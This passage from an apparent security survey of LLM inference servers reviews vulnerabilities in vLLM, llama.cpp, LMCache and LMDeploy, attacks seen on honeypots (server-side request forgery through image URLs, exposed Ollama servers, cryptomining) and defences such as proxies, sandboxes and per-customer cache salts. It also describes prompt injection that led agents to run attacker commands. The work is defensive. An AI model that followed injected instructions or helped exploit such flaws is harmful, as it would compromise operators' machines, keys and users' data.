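By default, only programs on the same machine can connect to this port, and the severity score of 9.8 assumes that the operator has changed this setting. Operators who share a cache between machines have to change it. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, accepted connections on every network interface. No fixed version existed when JFrog published its advisory. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), updated on October 16, lists versions from 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6 as affected, which suggests that 0.5.6 contains a fix.

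A prompt can't exploit this flaw, even though data derived from prompts passes through the port. The server's own code writes each message and inserts that data as ordinary values, so a user's words never become pickle instructions. Another flaw (CVE-2026-105756) could let a client crash vLLM's engine by sending a malformed cache salt, if vLLM used LMCache in this mode. The Hacker News gives that flaw a score of 6.5 and says it doesn't allow code execution.

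Other projects made the same mistake. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes a connection between LMDeploy servers where the program checked a message's type only after unpacking it. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described two similar vulnerabilities in SGLang. Orca Security, which found them, got no response from SGLang's maintainers before publication, but version 0.5.10 later fixed both.

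llama.cpp's RPC server has comparable problems without using pickle. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026), it skipped every check on an array's location if one field in the message was zero. An attacker could then read and write the program's memory and run code. The developers fixed this in build b8492.

The flaw disclosed in November, CVE-2026-137567, also involves a special case of zero. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that the server skipped its check when the destination of a copy was an array with no elements, which let an attacker choose where the data was written. Build b12658 fixed the flaw. It affected only machines running the optional RPC server, which llama.cpp's developers had already called "fragile and insecure" and warned against using on an open network.

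### What the broader surveys count

Three other studies examine larger samples, but they count different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | What it counts | How the researchers chose it | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues | 60 vulnerabilities in four servers | Searched the NVD for the servers' names | 42% involve malicious model files |
| Shifat and colleagues | 295 GitHub advisories, with 100 examined by hand | Searched for AI-related keywords | 44% supply chain; 18% prompt injection |
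| Ma and colleagues | 116 vulnerabilities in AI software | Started from 230 targets of a bug-bounty platform | 41 require the model to act |
| Liu and colleagues | 929 bugs in five inference engines | Sampled closed bug reports | 65% are crashes; 4% come from input and output handling |

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues ran a keyword search for advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. Of the 295 results, 35 concerned packages unrelated to language models. The researchers drew 100 advisories at random from the other 260 and labelled them using ten risk categories for AI applications. Thirty-seven advisories received more than one label.

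The 18% for prompt injection is the share of sampled flaws in which an input manipulates the model's behaviour, not the share that a prompt can exploit. A placeholder string that crashes a server before the model runs, for example, would not fit this definition. The sample also includes agent frameworks and other applications as well as inference servers. With 18 cases in a sample of 100, the true share among the 260 could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 12% to 24%.

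Shifat and colleagues found no new types of programming error. Code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization were the most common, and none of the ten most frequent types was memory corruption. This doesn't mean memory corruption is rare in inference servers, because the advisories covered packages from six registries, mostly for Python and JavaScript, and none of those registries is for C or C++ software. The search therefore probably missed most flaws in llama.cpp.

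Shifat and colleagues include vLLM's embedding flaw as an example of unsafe deserialization. They give the same label to flaws in internal ports, although the embedding attack needs only an API request. The label alone therefore doesn't show which flaws an ordinary client can reach.

Ma and colleagues searched three databases for vulnerabilities in the open-source projects listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people who find flaws in AI software. Only 116 of the 2,888 results had a clear connection to language models. In an earlier dataset of 1,229 vulnerabilities, they counted only 11 that required the model to act.

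The Qwen3-Coder parser flaw meets this condition, but the embedding and video flaws would not. In the newer set, 41 flaws meet it, and 21 of those are rated critical. That is a larger share than among other vulnerabilities in AI software, but the size of the difference is unclear because the paper's abstract gives 15.5 percentage points and its results section gives 28.8.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, studied bugs whether or not an attacker could use them. They randomly sampled closed bug reports from llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM, all filed by December 2024. Two researchers labelled each bug by its symptoms and cause.

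Of the 929 bugs, 603 caused a crash, and 363 of those crashes occurred while the engine was loading a model or serving requests. Liu and colleagues traced only 41 bugs (4%) to the handling of input and output, and 16 of those caused crashes. Requests could trigger a larger share of the bugs, because a bug triggered by input can be classed under another cause. In one case, llama.cpp crashed because it did not handle an out-of-range input, but they classed the cause as poor error handling.

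Many of these crashes affected only the person who reported them, for example when the engine failed to start on a certain GPU. Others resemble known vulnerabilities. In one report, vLLM crashed when it received requests with certain structured-output settings, and similar crashes received CVEs in 2025. Vulnerability databases may therefore list only a small part of the ways a request can stop a server.

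### What the counts leave out

All four studies cover open-source software, so they provide little evidence about the servers that large AI companies run themselves. Liu and colleagues excluded closed engines because outsiders can't read their bug reports. A company can also fix a flaw in its own service without requesting a CVE, because customers don't have to install an update. Google and Microsoft, for instance, fixed the special-token problem that Ding and Xu reported in the companies' cloud services, and a survey of open-source projects would not count those fixes. These databases therefore can't show whether closed servers have more or fewer flaws than open-source ones.

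Searching for CVEs by a server's name can also miss flaws in the libraries the server uses. For example, the memory error behind vLLM's video flaw was in FFmpeg. A similar error in an image decoder or a grammar compiler might have a CVE that doesn't mention any inference server.

Whether an open-source flaw receives a CVE depends partly on who pursues it. Cyera's researchers found ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, and VulnCheck assigned the CVEs after talks with the maintainers stalled. That investigation produced two thirds as many entries as Sen and colleagues had found for llama.cpp in total. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) describes a flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server that received a CVE from VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database. Nobody had responded to the original GitHub report, so it had closed automatically.

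The count excludes some other reports. oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026), a public mailing-list message, describes several flaws in llama.cpp's model-file parsers and marks one as a "CVE Candidate". In October, one GitHub user filed six more reports about LMCache. When The Hacker News wrote about them, they had no CVEs and the maintainers had not confirmed them. Leaving out all these reports may undercount vulnerabilities, but some may be wrong, so including them all could overcount.

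Severity ratings are just as uneven. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) rates an integer overflow in llama.cpp's code for reading GGUF files at 8.9, assuming that an attacker can exploit it over a network without any user action. The developers' fix missed some cases in the same function, and Intruder lists the remaining flaw at 7.8, assuming a local attack and a user who opens the file. The scores come from different versions of the scoring system, but their assumptions about the attacker also conflict, even though both attacks use a malicious model file.

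Severity scores also differ between databases for flaws that a request can trigger. Averlon's database lists llama.cpp's `n_discard` flaw at 9.8, while OSV lists it at 8.8 because its rating includes a requirement that a user take some action. A survey that counted only critical flaws would include or omit this flaw depending on which database the researchers used.

The number of reported flaws also depends on where researchers look, and after one finds a flaw, others often examine the same component. Faisal reports that the November flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server was the third critical one there in about five weeks. The component is probably unsafe, but this cluster of reports doesn't show that it became less safe that autumn.

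Sen and colleagues' survey included no llama.cpp flaws in the API input category, at least partly because of a lack of testing. The testing tool they built then ran five tests on llama.cpp in 18 seconds and found two previously unknown flaws that let deeply nested output formats crash the server. In November, developers fixed another flaw in llama.cpp's handling of grammars, CVE-2026-137057, which let a client hang the server.

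The same tool detected nine known flaws in vLLM 0.8.3, which the paper presents as evidence that old vulnerabilities remain in recent releases. The detections confirm that the tool works, but they don't show that current versions are still vulnerable, because the developers fixed several flaws of these types in version 0.9.0 in 2025.

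## Attacks observed on deployed servers

Attackers may never use a flaw that researchers have disclosed. Most evidence of real attacks on AI software comes from break-ins that security companies have investigated and from honeypots, decoy systems that record what strangers do to them.

Much of this evidence concerns LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards an organisation's requests to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The gateway stores the organisation's API keys for all of these companies (Palmer, 2026, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*). Attacks on gateways show that criminals want access to models, but they reveal little about the security of inference servers, the software that runs the models.

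### The LMDeploy attack of April 2026

One well-documented attack on an inference server used the data in a chat request. LMDeploy downloaded images from any web address a client supplied, without checking whether the address belonged to a private network, according to the maintainers' advisory quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-33626, has a severity score of 7.5.

Suppose a firewall lets strangers reach only a server's chat interface, and a database on the same machine accepts only local connections. A stranger can't contact the database directly, but can submit its address as an image URL. The server then connects to that address, and its error message may reveal that a database is there. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery.

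The security company Sysdig set up a honeypot running a vulnerable version of LMDeploy. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes ten requests that one attacker sent to the honeypot in under nine minutes on April 22. Six of the requests included an address that supposedly pointed to an image.

| Time (UTC) | What the attacker requested | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 03:35 | An "image" from Amazon's metadata service, which gives cloud machines their credentials | Steal access to the cloud account |
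| 03:37 | An "image" from the usual port of Redis, a database | Find out whether Redis was running |
| 03:41 | An "image" from an outside site that logs its visitors | Check that the server could reach the internet |
| 03:41 | The home page, the list of API functions and a chat reply without an image | Look for other functions to attack |
| 03:42 | A command that disconnects one LMDeploy engine from another | Disrupt the service |
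| 03:43 | "Images" from three more ports on the same machine | Find other internal services |

The attacker switched between two models, and Sysdig suggests this was in case one refused suspicious input. A refusal would not have stopped the download, because the server fetches the file before the model runs.

Sysdig does not report that the attacker stole or disrupted anything. The disconnection command did not name an engine, so it probably would have had no effect on a real server either. Stealing the credentials may also have been harder than Sysdig implies, because the metadata service replies with text, which an image decoder should reject. The attacker would have needed an error message or some other way to read the reply. But Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reports that attackers stole credentials through the same type of flaw in MLflow,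 a program for managing machine-learning projects.

The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. The advisory had been on LMDeploy's own GitHub page for three and a half days by then, but Sysdig does not count that time because such pages are hard to search. No exploit code was public, but Sysdig argues that the advisory contained enough detail for an attacker to write some, possibly with a language model's help.

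LMDeploy read a valid request, connected to a valid address and waited for a file, as it would for any image. This let the attacker use the server's network access. The attack did not corrupt memory or run the attacker's code, so bounds checks, randomised memory addresses or rewriting the server in a safer programming language would not have prevented it.

The wording of the prompt made no difference either, because the address was in a separate field of the request, which the author of a web page normally can't fill in. Hugging Face's inference server, by contrast, took links from the prompt text.

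### The official list of exploited flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In June, The Hacker News (2026) covered the agency's warnings about AI software, as did SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) in August, eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) in September and Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) in November.

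| Date | Software | What the flaw allows |
|---|---|---|
| June | LiteLLM (CVE-2026-42271) | Any user with an account can run commands on the machine |
| August | Ray, which spreads Python work across machines (CVE-2025-62593) | A malicious website can run code through a developer's browser |
| September 2 | LiteLLM (CVE-2026-59822) | A client can connect to tools without a valid key |
| September 2 | Starlette, a Python web framework (CVE-2026-48710) | A client can get around login checks |
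| September 2 | Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows | A stranger can run commands without logging in |
| November 18 | LiteLLM (CVE-2026-40217) | An attacker can run code on the gateway |

None of these entries is for an inference server. Starlette comes closest because, as Forkast notes, vLLM is built on it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) describes a login bypass in vLLM that also involved Starlette. CISA's June assessment in that record listed a proof of concept but no real attacks. Investigators have linked the Starlette flaw in the catalogue to attacks on LiteLLM, where it could let attackers exploit CVE-2026-42271 without an account.

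CISA's catalogue can list a flaw months after attackers start trying to exploit it. The security company Zenity ran decoy gateways and inference servers around the world. Its *Proof Over Prediction* reports attempts to exploit CVE-2026-40217 within five days of the flaw's disclosure on April 10, more than seven months before CISA listed it. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

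### Stolen computing time

The simplest way to misuse an inference server is to send it ordinary prompts at the owner's expense. An attacker needs no software flaw to do this if the owner has left the server open to the internet without a login. MEXC's *Hackers are hijacking unprotected AI models to steal computing power* (2026) describes a study in which the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers. The researchers collected 7.23 million observations over 300 days.

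TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online* reports a much lower count of just over 1,100, which Cisco Talos obtained from a quick search on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. A long study also counts servers that are online only briefly, which probably explains part of the gap. Neither figure measures how many servers attackers used.

Honeypots show that people search for such servers on a large scale. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses accounted for 80,469 of them, all within eleven days. Whoever ran them tried the names of more than 73 models, apparently to find gateways that would give free access to commercial services. The prompts were harmless, and the most common was "hi", sent 32,716 times.

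Some people use the exposed servers they find, or sell access to them. Zenity discovered that one group had added an exposed server to its workflow as a backup after running out of paid credits elsewhere. Another attacker used one to power Strix, an automated security-testing agent, against a French shopping site. Techzine describes an operation that sold access to other people's model servers, and says that attempts to exploit a server began within hours after it appeared in scan results.

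Other attackers take over the whole machine and use it to mine cryptocurrency. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a campaign that Lumen, a network company, has tracked since April 2026. Infected machines found their control server through four words in a poem on GitHub. Most victims appeared to be running vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama. These were real victims rather than honeypots, but the attackers most likely got into the LiteLLM machines through a flaw in the gateway that its developers had fixed in April.

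### Stolen keys and data

The best evidence of data theft comes from break-ins at real organisations. Microsoft (2026) investigated three of them. In the first, attackers ran commands on a LiteLLM gateway and copied its keys and database password. They then used the password to download more keys from the database. They also installed mining software.

The second victim ran RAGFlow, a program that lets a model answer questions from an organisation's documents. The attackers altered the program to send them a copy of each new model provider key that someone entered. In the third case, attackers used Kestra to run commands, searched neighbouring containers for passwords and installed a cryptocurrency miner.

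Zenity's decoys recorded almost 3,000 attempts to make the LiteLLM gateway send requests to the attackers' machines. The LMDeploy attack used the same type of request forgery, but here the attackers wanted the keys that the gateway would include in its requests.

Neither Microsoft nor Zenity describes an attacker reading other users' prompts from an inference server's memory or KV cache. Stolen keys are easier to use or sell than other users' prompts.

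### Management interfaces

An inference server or gateway usually has administrative functions as well as a chat interface. LiteLLM, for example, lets users test a tool server's settings before saving them. The settings can include a command that starts the tool server, and LiteLLM ran whatever command the request contained (CVE-2026-42271). Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who supplied a command that installed a cryptocurrency miner and then answered like a genuine tool server, so the test appeared to succeed.

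A coordinated campaign targeted another of LiteLLM's management functions, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Zenity Labs Reveals How Attackers are Weaponizing Enterprise AI Infrastructure*. Palmer explains that LiteLLM did not check whether the person changing its configuration was an administrator (CVE-2026-35029). Any user could therefore potentially take over the gateway.

Attackers also target the management functions of inference servers. One campaign against GreyNoise's honeypots used Ollama's function for downloading models to make the server contact an outside machine. GreyNoise thinks security researchers were probably responsible, because they often use this method to check for a flaw. In another attack, on a honeypot run by the internet company Akamai, the attackers got in through Ollama's function for creating models, not through a chat. They installed a program that could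 mine cryptocurrency and run commands with Ollama's permissions.

### Attacks through prompt content

No public report appears to confirm an attack in which a prompt's content exploited an inference server. The nearest case comes from Wiz, whose honeypots also included agent software such as LangChain and Flowise. Attackers sent prompts meant to make an agent run a command that contacted a machine they controlled. If the contact arrived, they knew the agent had run the command, even if its reply didn't show it. They could then send further commands, and in successful sessions they installed a cryptocurrency miner on the honeypot.

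Wiz inferred the injections from the commands that ran on the machine. It did not capture the prompts, but it published a reconstruction of what one probably looked like. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because Node-RED, one of the programs attacked, can run system commands without a model. An attacker could therefore have left similar traces without prompt injection.

Even if Wiz is right, the damage occurred on the agent's machine. The attacks are real-world versions of the Semantic Kernel experiments, but not of the `eval` flaw in vLLM's parser.

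### Why attacks might go unreported

Investigators often can't tell how an attacker got in. Microsoft found several known flaws that could explain the RAGFlow break-in, but could not determine which one the attackers had used, if any. The malicious code ran inside the application's process, so the records of activity on the machine did not show where it had entered. An exploit of vLLM's `eval` flaw would have been hard to trace for the same reason. To identify it, an operator would have needed the model's exact output, which many servers don't store.

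Attackers also try to keep evidence out of the logs. In the attacks that Wiz attributes to prompt injection, the attackers put their instructions on a public text-sharing site and had the compromised machine download them. A log of prompts would therefore have contained only part of the attack.

An operator may mistake an attack for an ordinary bug. The vulnerability tracker vuln.today describes CVE-2026-116181, a flaw in vLLM from version 0.20.1 up to the 0.28 releases. A client could stop the engine by listing a stop token that was not in the model's vocabulary. In one version of the code that runs the model, the same flaw could cause an out-of-bounds write on the GPU and change the scores of other tokens. The operator would see a crash or strange answers, both of which have many innocent causes. Automatic restarts make an attack easier to miss because they restore service before anyone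 has looked at the failed process.

CISA's catalogue lists only flaws that have a CVE. The special-token crashes in Ollama and TensorRT-LLM apparently have none, so the catalogue could not include them even if attackers had exploited them.

Companies that run their own closed servers may know of attacks they have not disclosed. Outsiders can't examine the companies' logs, so they can't estimate the number of undisclosed incidents from public data.

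Attackers may also have little need for difficult exploits. In June 2026, someone took over a cloud machine running LiteLLM and used it to mine cryptocurrency. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) calls the abuse ordinary. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* explains that the attacker got in by guessing a remote-login password. The vLLM video attack would have taken far more preparation.

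QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* provides stronger evidence of this preference. In July 2026, the Chinese security team discovered NadMesh, a network of infected machines that searches for others to infect. It looks up Ollama servers and other AI services on Shodan and moves them towards the front of its queue. But the attacks XLab lists exploit other software, such as unprotected databases, container systems and tool servers. An attacker can therefore choose a machine because it runs an inference server but break in through other software.

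NadMesh also tries to avoid honeypots by blacklisting any address with ten or more recorded deployments. Honeypots may therefore miss some of the more careful attackers.

Honeypots are even less likely to catch an attack delivered through a web page or document, because such an attack begins when a real user's assistant reads the malicious text, and a decoy server has no users. Most honeypots also can't detect attacks by paying customers of a commercial service, who have valid accounts and whose traffic looks like everyone else's.

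## Defences for the serving software

Most defences against prompt injection depend on what a text means. A filter looks for instructions aimed at the model, and safety training teaches the model to refuse some of them. These defences do little to protect the serving software, because most of its flaws depend on an input's length or format, on marker strings, or on the timing of several requests. In the vLLM video attack, for example, a filter would have found only a link to a video.

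A filter that uses a language model needs its own inference server, which has to tokenize the same hostile text. A placeholder string that crashes the main server could therefore crash the filter first. Chromium's guidelines, which treat all model output as untrusted, also rule out using models to sanitize data. llama.cpp's security policy nevertheless includes models that detect prompt injection among its precautions for untrusted input, although they would not have caught a negative `n_discard`.

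Injection defences help when an attacker has to steer the model into producing harmful output. For example, a model more resistant to injection would have made it harder for a web page to exploit the `eval` call in vLLM's Qwen3-Coder parser, but would have done little against a client with direct API access, whose request could look harmless.

### Limits on what a request may contain

A reverse proxy is a program that receives every request first and forwards only those that meet its rules. vLLM's guide calls a reverse proxy the most effective protection because it can permit the paths that users need and block all others. Chaudary (2026), in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, tested vLLM 0.33.0 on November 9 with an API key configured. A request without the key failed on the usual chat path but succeeded on `/invocations`. Adding a list of permitted paths in nginx, a common web server,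 prevented this bypass. The main drawback is having another program to maintain.

Blocking paths doesn't help against flaws in the chat function itself, so the proxy should also check the fields of each request. According to GCVE, vLLM versions from 0.5.5 until the fix in 0.11.1 let clients pass extra settings to the chat template and used them before validating them. Some settings could block the API server for long periods. Many chat applications have no reason to let users control these settings, or `n_discard` in llama.cpp. A proxy that built a new request from only the fields an application needs would have stopped both attacks, even before anyone knew of the flaws. But developers have to update such a proxy whenever they add a feature.

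Size limits protect against inputs that use up memory if the server applies them early enough. By default, vLLM stops downloading a media file once it exceeds 256 MB, and rejects an image of more than about 179 million pixels before reserving memory for it. But each limit applies to a single item. An image just under the pixel limit takes up about 537 MB at three bytes per pixel, so 20 of them at once need nearly 11 GB. Operators therefore have to consider the number of simultaneous requests when choosing limits. Setting one of these limits to 0 turns it off.

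Operators can also limit how many alternative answers a client can request for one prompt. vLLM accepts up to 16,384 per request by default, which at 1,000 tokens each is 16.4 million tokens of output. The guide suggests a maximum of 64 or 128 for public services. A limit of 64 would reduce the total to 64,000 tokens, and few users would notice the difference.

Rate limits are harder to design. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues that starved eight clients, the attacker never had more than one request open, so a cap on simultaneous requests would not have helped. A limit has to reflect the processor time a customer uses, which the server may be able to measure only after doing the work. Operators can at least monitor the processor time each request takes and slow down customers whose requests use an unusually large amount.

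### Features and addresses to block

Disabling unused features reduces the code an attacker can reach. Turning off prompt embeddings, for example, removes the route used in CVE-2025-62164, and a service that accepts only text doesn't need them. Operators should still check that the feature is really off. GCVE describes another flaw, fixed in vLLM 0.11.1, that let a client crash a server for media models by sending image or audio embeddings of the wrong shape, even if the model did not support such embeddings. A proxy that rejects the embedding fields protects the server regardless of how vLLM handles them.

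Choosing a text-only model removes several risks, since the server then doesn't need to decode media, download files from URLs in requests or count image markers. An operator who needs images but not video can have the proxy reject video. The vLLM video flaw is good evidence for this approach, because it affected only servers whose model accepted video.

Cyera found two use-after-free flaws in llama.cpp's server, and both require the option that unloads an idle model to free memory. Cyera therefore advises operators to leave this option off on any server that accepts untrusted requests. The model then stays in memory even when idle, which may leave too little memory for other models on a shared GPU.

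In a July message, Corona (2026) described a flaw in llama.cpp's web interface that could let an attacker run tools, including operating-system commands. Turning off the interface or its tools prevents the attack. An API key doesn't help if the victim's browser already has it.

If the server has to download media, the operator can restrict downloads to a list of trusted domains. This prevents attacks like the one on LMDeploy, in which a client used the server to contact internal addresses. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4*, an advisory for a flaw of this type in vLLM, gives the `--allowed-media-domains` option as the fix. It also explains that operators shouldn't rely on the software that manages the servers to restrict downloads, because that software can't easily distinguish a download the engine needs from one a malicious user requested.

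A trusted site can redirect the server to an internal address, so operators should turn off redirects as well as limit the server to a list of trusted domains. vLLM leaves both settings to the operator. *Security Considerations* for OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, describes a safer default in which the server blocks all media addresses and redirects until the operator permits them. With these restrictions, users can no longer submit a link to an arbitrary website, but an application can still let them upload the file.

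### Markers, files and parsers

Ding and Xu recommend sanitizing the reserved tokens in users' text to prevent special-token crashes. A proxy could delete every string on the model publisher's list, but this would also damage legitimate questions about prompt formats, and the list may be incomplete. The separate encoder that Yang and colleagues proposed avoids both problems because it treats all of a user's text as ordinary text. To use it, developers would have to change how the server assembles prompts, which is more work than adding a filter.

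Until they do, comparing media markers with the attached files is an easy way to prevent crashes like vLLM's, but it does not stop forged speaker markers.

Safe loading formats protect against files and messages that contain code. Unlike pickle, they store only numbers, text and sizes, so an attacker has nowhere to put instructions. Replacing pickle in the channels between servers would have prevented the flaws in vLLM, LMDeploy and LMCache that let anyone who could reach an internal port run code. The main drawback is that developers must define a fixed format for every kind of message.

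Using pickle in a restricted mode is less reliable than using a pure data format. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM* (2026), a crafted model file could run code despite PyTorch's `weights_only` option (CVE-2025-32434). Pure data formats still carry some risk. GGUF files caused many memory errors because programs used the sizes stored in them without checking, so the loader has to check every size and position against the file's actual length.

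vLLM also stores compiled code and other results in cache directories on disk and loads them without checking whether someone has changed them. Anyone who can write to these directories may be able to run code on the server. Restricting the directories to the server's own account costs nothing.

Tool-call parsers should read a model's output only as data. Parsing arguments as JSON, and returning them as plain text if that fails, would have prevented CVE-2025-9141 with almost no loss of function. This probably prevents more damage for the effort required than any other defence here.

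It doesn't stop slow regular expressions, which need a different matching method. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows developers to run untrusted patterns on untrusted text with RE2, a library whose matching time grows in proportion to the text's length. To achieve this, RE2 leaves out some features, such as the ability to require that a later part of the text repeat an earlier one, so developers may have to rewrite some patterns.

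### Separate caches for separate customers

vLLM can separate customers' cached results with a salt, a secret value that the server includes in the hash of a prompt's first block. Because each hash depends on the one before it, two customers with different salts never share a cached block. This stops an attacker from timing replies to guess another customer's prompt, or from planting a false cache entry for that customer. vLLM recommends a random salt of 256 bits, since an attacker could guess an account name.

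The salt is optional, so an application that serves several customers has to add it to every request. For images, the guide also recommends either random identifiers or none. If the client sends no identifier, the server identifies the image by its content, which is safe but requires hashing the file each time.

Separate caches make the server repeat work. Suppose 100 customers use the same 2,000-token system prompt. In a shared cache, the prompt fills 125 blocks of 16 tokens, and the server processes it once. With a salt for each customer, the server processes it 100 times and needs 12,500 blocks to store all the copies. Colleagues in one organisation can share a salt to save some of this work if they trust each other with the contents of their prompts.

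A salt affects only which stored results a request may reuse. All customers' blocks remain in the same pool of GPU memory, so a wrong block number could still mix their data. The salt also doesn't prevent one customer from slowing down the others. A separate server for each customer solves both problems, but each server needs its own copy of the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 140 GB per customer. Only customers with very sensitive data are likely to pay for a separate server.

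### Containing a compromised server

Because these measures will sometimes fail, operators also need to limit what an attacker can do after taking over the server. Radway and colleagues examined vLLM and llama.cpp in August 2026 and found that neither restricts its own access to the operating system, so operators have to add these restrictions themselves.

Radway and colleagues describe a setup, based on common industry practice, in which the inference server can read the model's weights and its configuration but not change them. The server can write only to a small area for compiled GPU code, and it can use only some of the operating system's functions. Users reach it through a separate gateway that checks their credentials first. The server can't open outbound connections, so attackers who run code on it can't download more tools or use it to reach the rest of the network.

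An inference server can't download media from the internet if its outbound connections are blocked. The application can instead fetch each file and include it in the request. The file is then sent in base64 encoding, which makes it about a third larger, and the application is now the one that might be made to contact internal addresses. However, the application can run its downloader on a machine with no access to internal services, while an inference server usually needs access to some of them.

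Running media decoders in a separate process can limit the damage from their flaws. Chromium decodes an untrusted PNG image in a restricted process, then passes the resulting plain array of pixels to a more privileged one. An inference server could do the same. For an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with three bytes each, the main process would only need to check that it had received exactly three million bytes. The overflow in FFmpeg would still have given an attacker control of the decoder, but not of the process holding everyone's requests.

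vLLM currently decodes media inside its API server, and moving this work to another process would mean copying large arrays. There are no published measurements of how much this would slow down an inference server.

Operators can run the server in a container or a virtual machine. Containers share the host's operating-system kernel, while each virtual machine has its own. Radway and colleagues recommend virtual machines for every component of a system that runs an untrusted model, because the kernel offers programs a much larger and less precisely defined set of functions than virtual hardware does. They acknowledge that some of their proposals require considerable engineering and may reduce performance.

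Bad configuration can defeat either form of isolation. Radway and colleagues note that deployment guides widely recommend container settings that grant dangerous administrative rights. In their test, a chain of known flaws and a badly configured virtual machine let an attack pass both barriers, although they only simulated the last step. Their case for virtual machines is plausible, but it rests on the number of possible weaknesses, not on a measured comparison of inference servers.

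Memory-safe languages prevent many memory errors. The Chromium project cites a Microsoft engineer's estimate that about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixes each year involve memory safety. The benefit would probably be large for llama.cpp, which is written in C++. It would be smaller for vLLM, which is already mostly written in Python. Python did not prevent the `eval` flaw, the shared-cache attacks or the slow regular expressions. Rewriting the rest of vLLM would not protect its GPU kernels, because even kernels written in a Python-like language compile to GPU instructions without memory protection.

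### The browser "rule of two"

Chromium's developers faced a similar problem in web browsers, which also have to process files from strangers quickly. Their rule of two, which Willison, in *Chromium Docs*, dates to 2019, is that a piece of code may have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it is in a memory-unsafe language, such as C or C++;
- it runs with high privilege.

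Chromium's developers count a process as highly privileged if it has the permissions of an ordinary user account, because it can then do anything that user can. They treat a Java function as unsafe even if all it does is pass an image to C++ code, so writing the outer layer in a safe language is not enough. By the same standard, Python code that calls a C or C++ image decoder is unsafe.

Radway and colleagues have applied the rule to inference servers. The following table applies it to parts of llama.cpp and vLLM without a sandbox, using Chromium's definitions.

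| Code | Untrustworthy input? | Unsafe language? | High privilege? | Follows the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp's server (one process) | Yes: JSON, text and media | Yes | Yes | No |
| vLLM's chat templates | Yes: messages and tool definitions | No: Python | Yes | Yes |
| vLLM's media decoding | Yes: images, audio and video | Yes: libraries in C and C++ | Yes | No |
| vLLM's GPU kernels, for text prompts | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

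The dispute in the last row is over whether token numbers count as dangerous input. Chromium's exemption for models that only tokenize text implies they don't, while Radway and colleagues regard GPU kernels as a risk like any other C++ code. The exemption seems reasonable for short text but less so for very long prompts, and it doesn't apply to embeddings.

A sandbox around llama.cpp would remove the third property and make the whole server comply with the rule. But an attacker who took over the server inside the sandbox could still read every user's prompts. Browsers reduce this risk by running different websites in separate processes, so code that takes over one process can't read another site's data. The closest equivalent for an inference server is a separate process for each customer, which would use the extra memory described above.

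The rule also restricts developers. In another document, Chromium's security team says the rule has kept some features from shipping. The browser itself doesn't follow the rule everywhere. On Windows, the process that handles network data is written in C++ and runs without a sandbox by default. Chromium's developers concentrate on preventing new violations while gradually removing old ones, which would also be realistic for developers of inference servers.

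### What a contained attacker can still reach

Even a well-designed sandbox has to give the inference server access to the model and users' requests. An attacker who controls the server can therefore read the prompts and replies it is handling, read whatever remains in the KV cache, and change replies. If an agent acts on those replies, the attacker can choose the agent's tool calls without having to manipulate the model.

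The attacker can read the model's weights too, which matters mainly if the model is private. Blocking outbound connections doesn't fully prevent theft, because the attacker can hide data in the server's replies to their own requests. Limiting the size of replies would slow this down. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 GB, so at 10 MB per minute the theft would take about 27 hours. An access key fits in a single reply, so this limit would not protect keys.

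Operators should keep keys out of the server's memory where possible. When vLLM spreads its work across machines with the Ray framework, it copies almost all environment variables, which often contain keys, from the main process to the workers. According to vLLM's guide, another program under the same user account on a worker machine may be able to read them. Operators can list variables that vLLM should not copy, but the guide recommends keeping credentials out of environment variables. A secrets manager can supply credentials when the server needs them.

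Restarting a compromised server removes code that exists only in memory. If the attacker has written code to vLLM's cache directory, the server could load that code when it restarts. Operators should restart from a clean copy of the directory and replace any keys that the server could read.

### What the projects promise

vLLM's security policy commits the project to different procedures for different levels of severity. A vulnerability management team develops fixes for critical and high-severity flaws in private and may warn selected companies a few days before release. Fixes for moderate and low-severity flaws are public from the start. The policy argues that this speeds up review and adoption. It also means that an attacker can read about a denial-of-service flaw, which vLLM normally rates as moderate, before operators have a new version to install. The policy sets no deadline for fixes.

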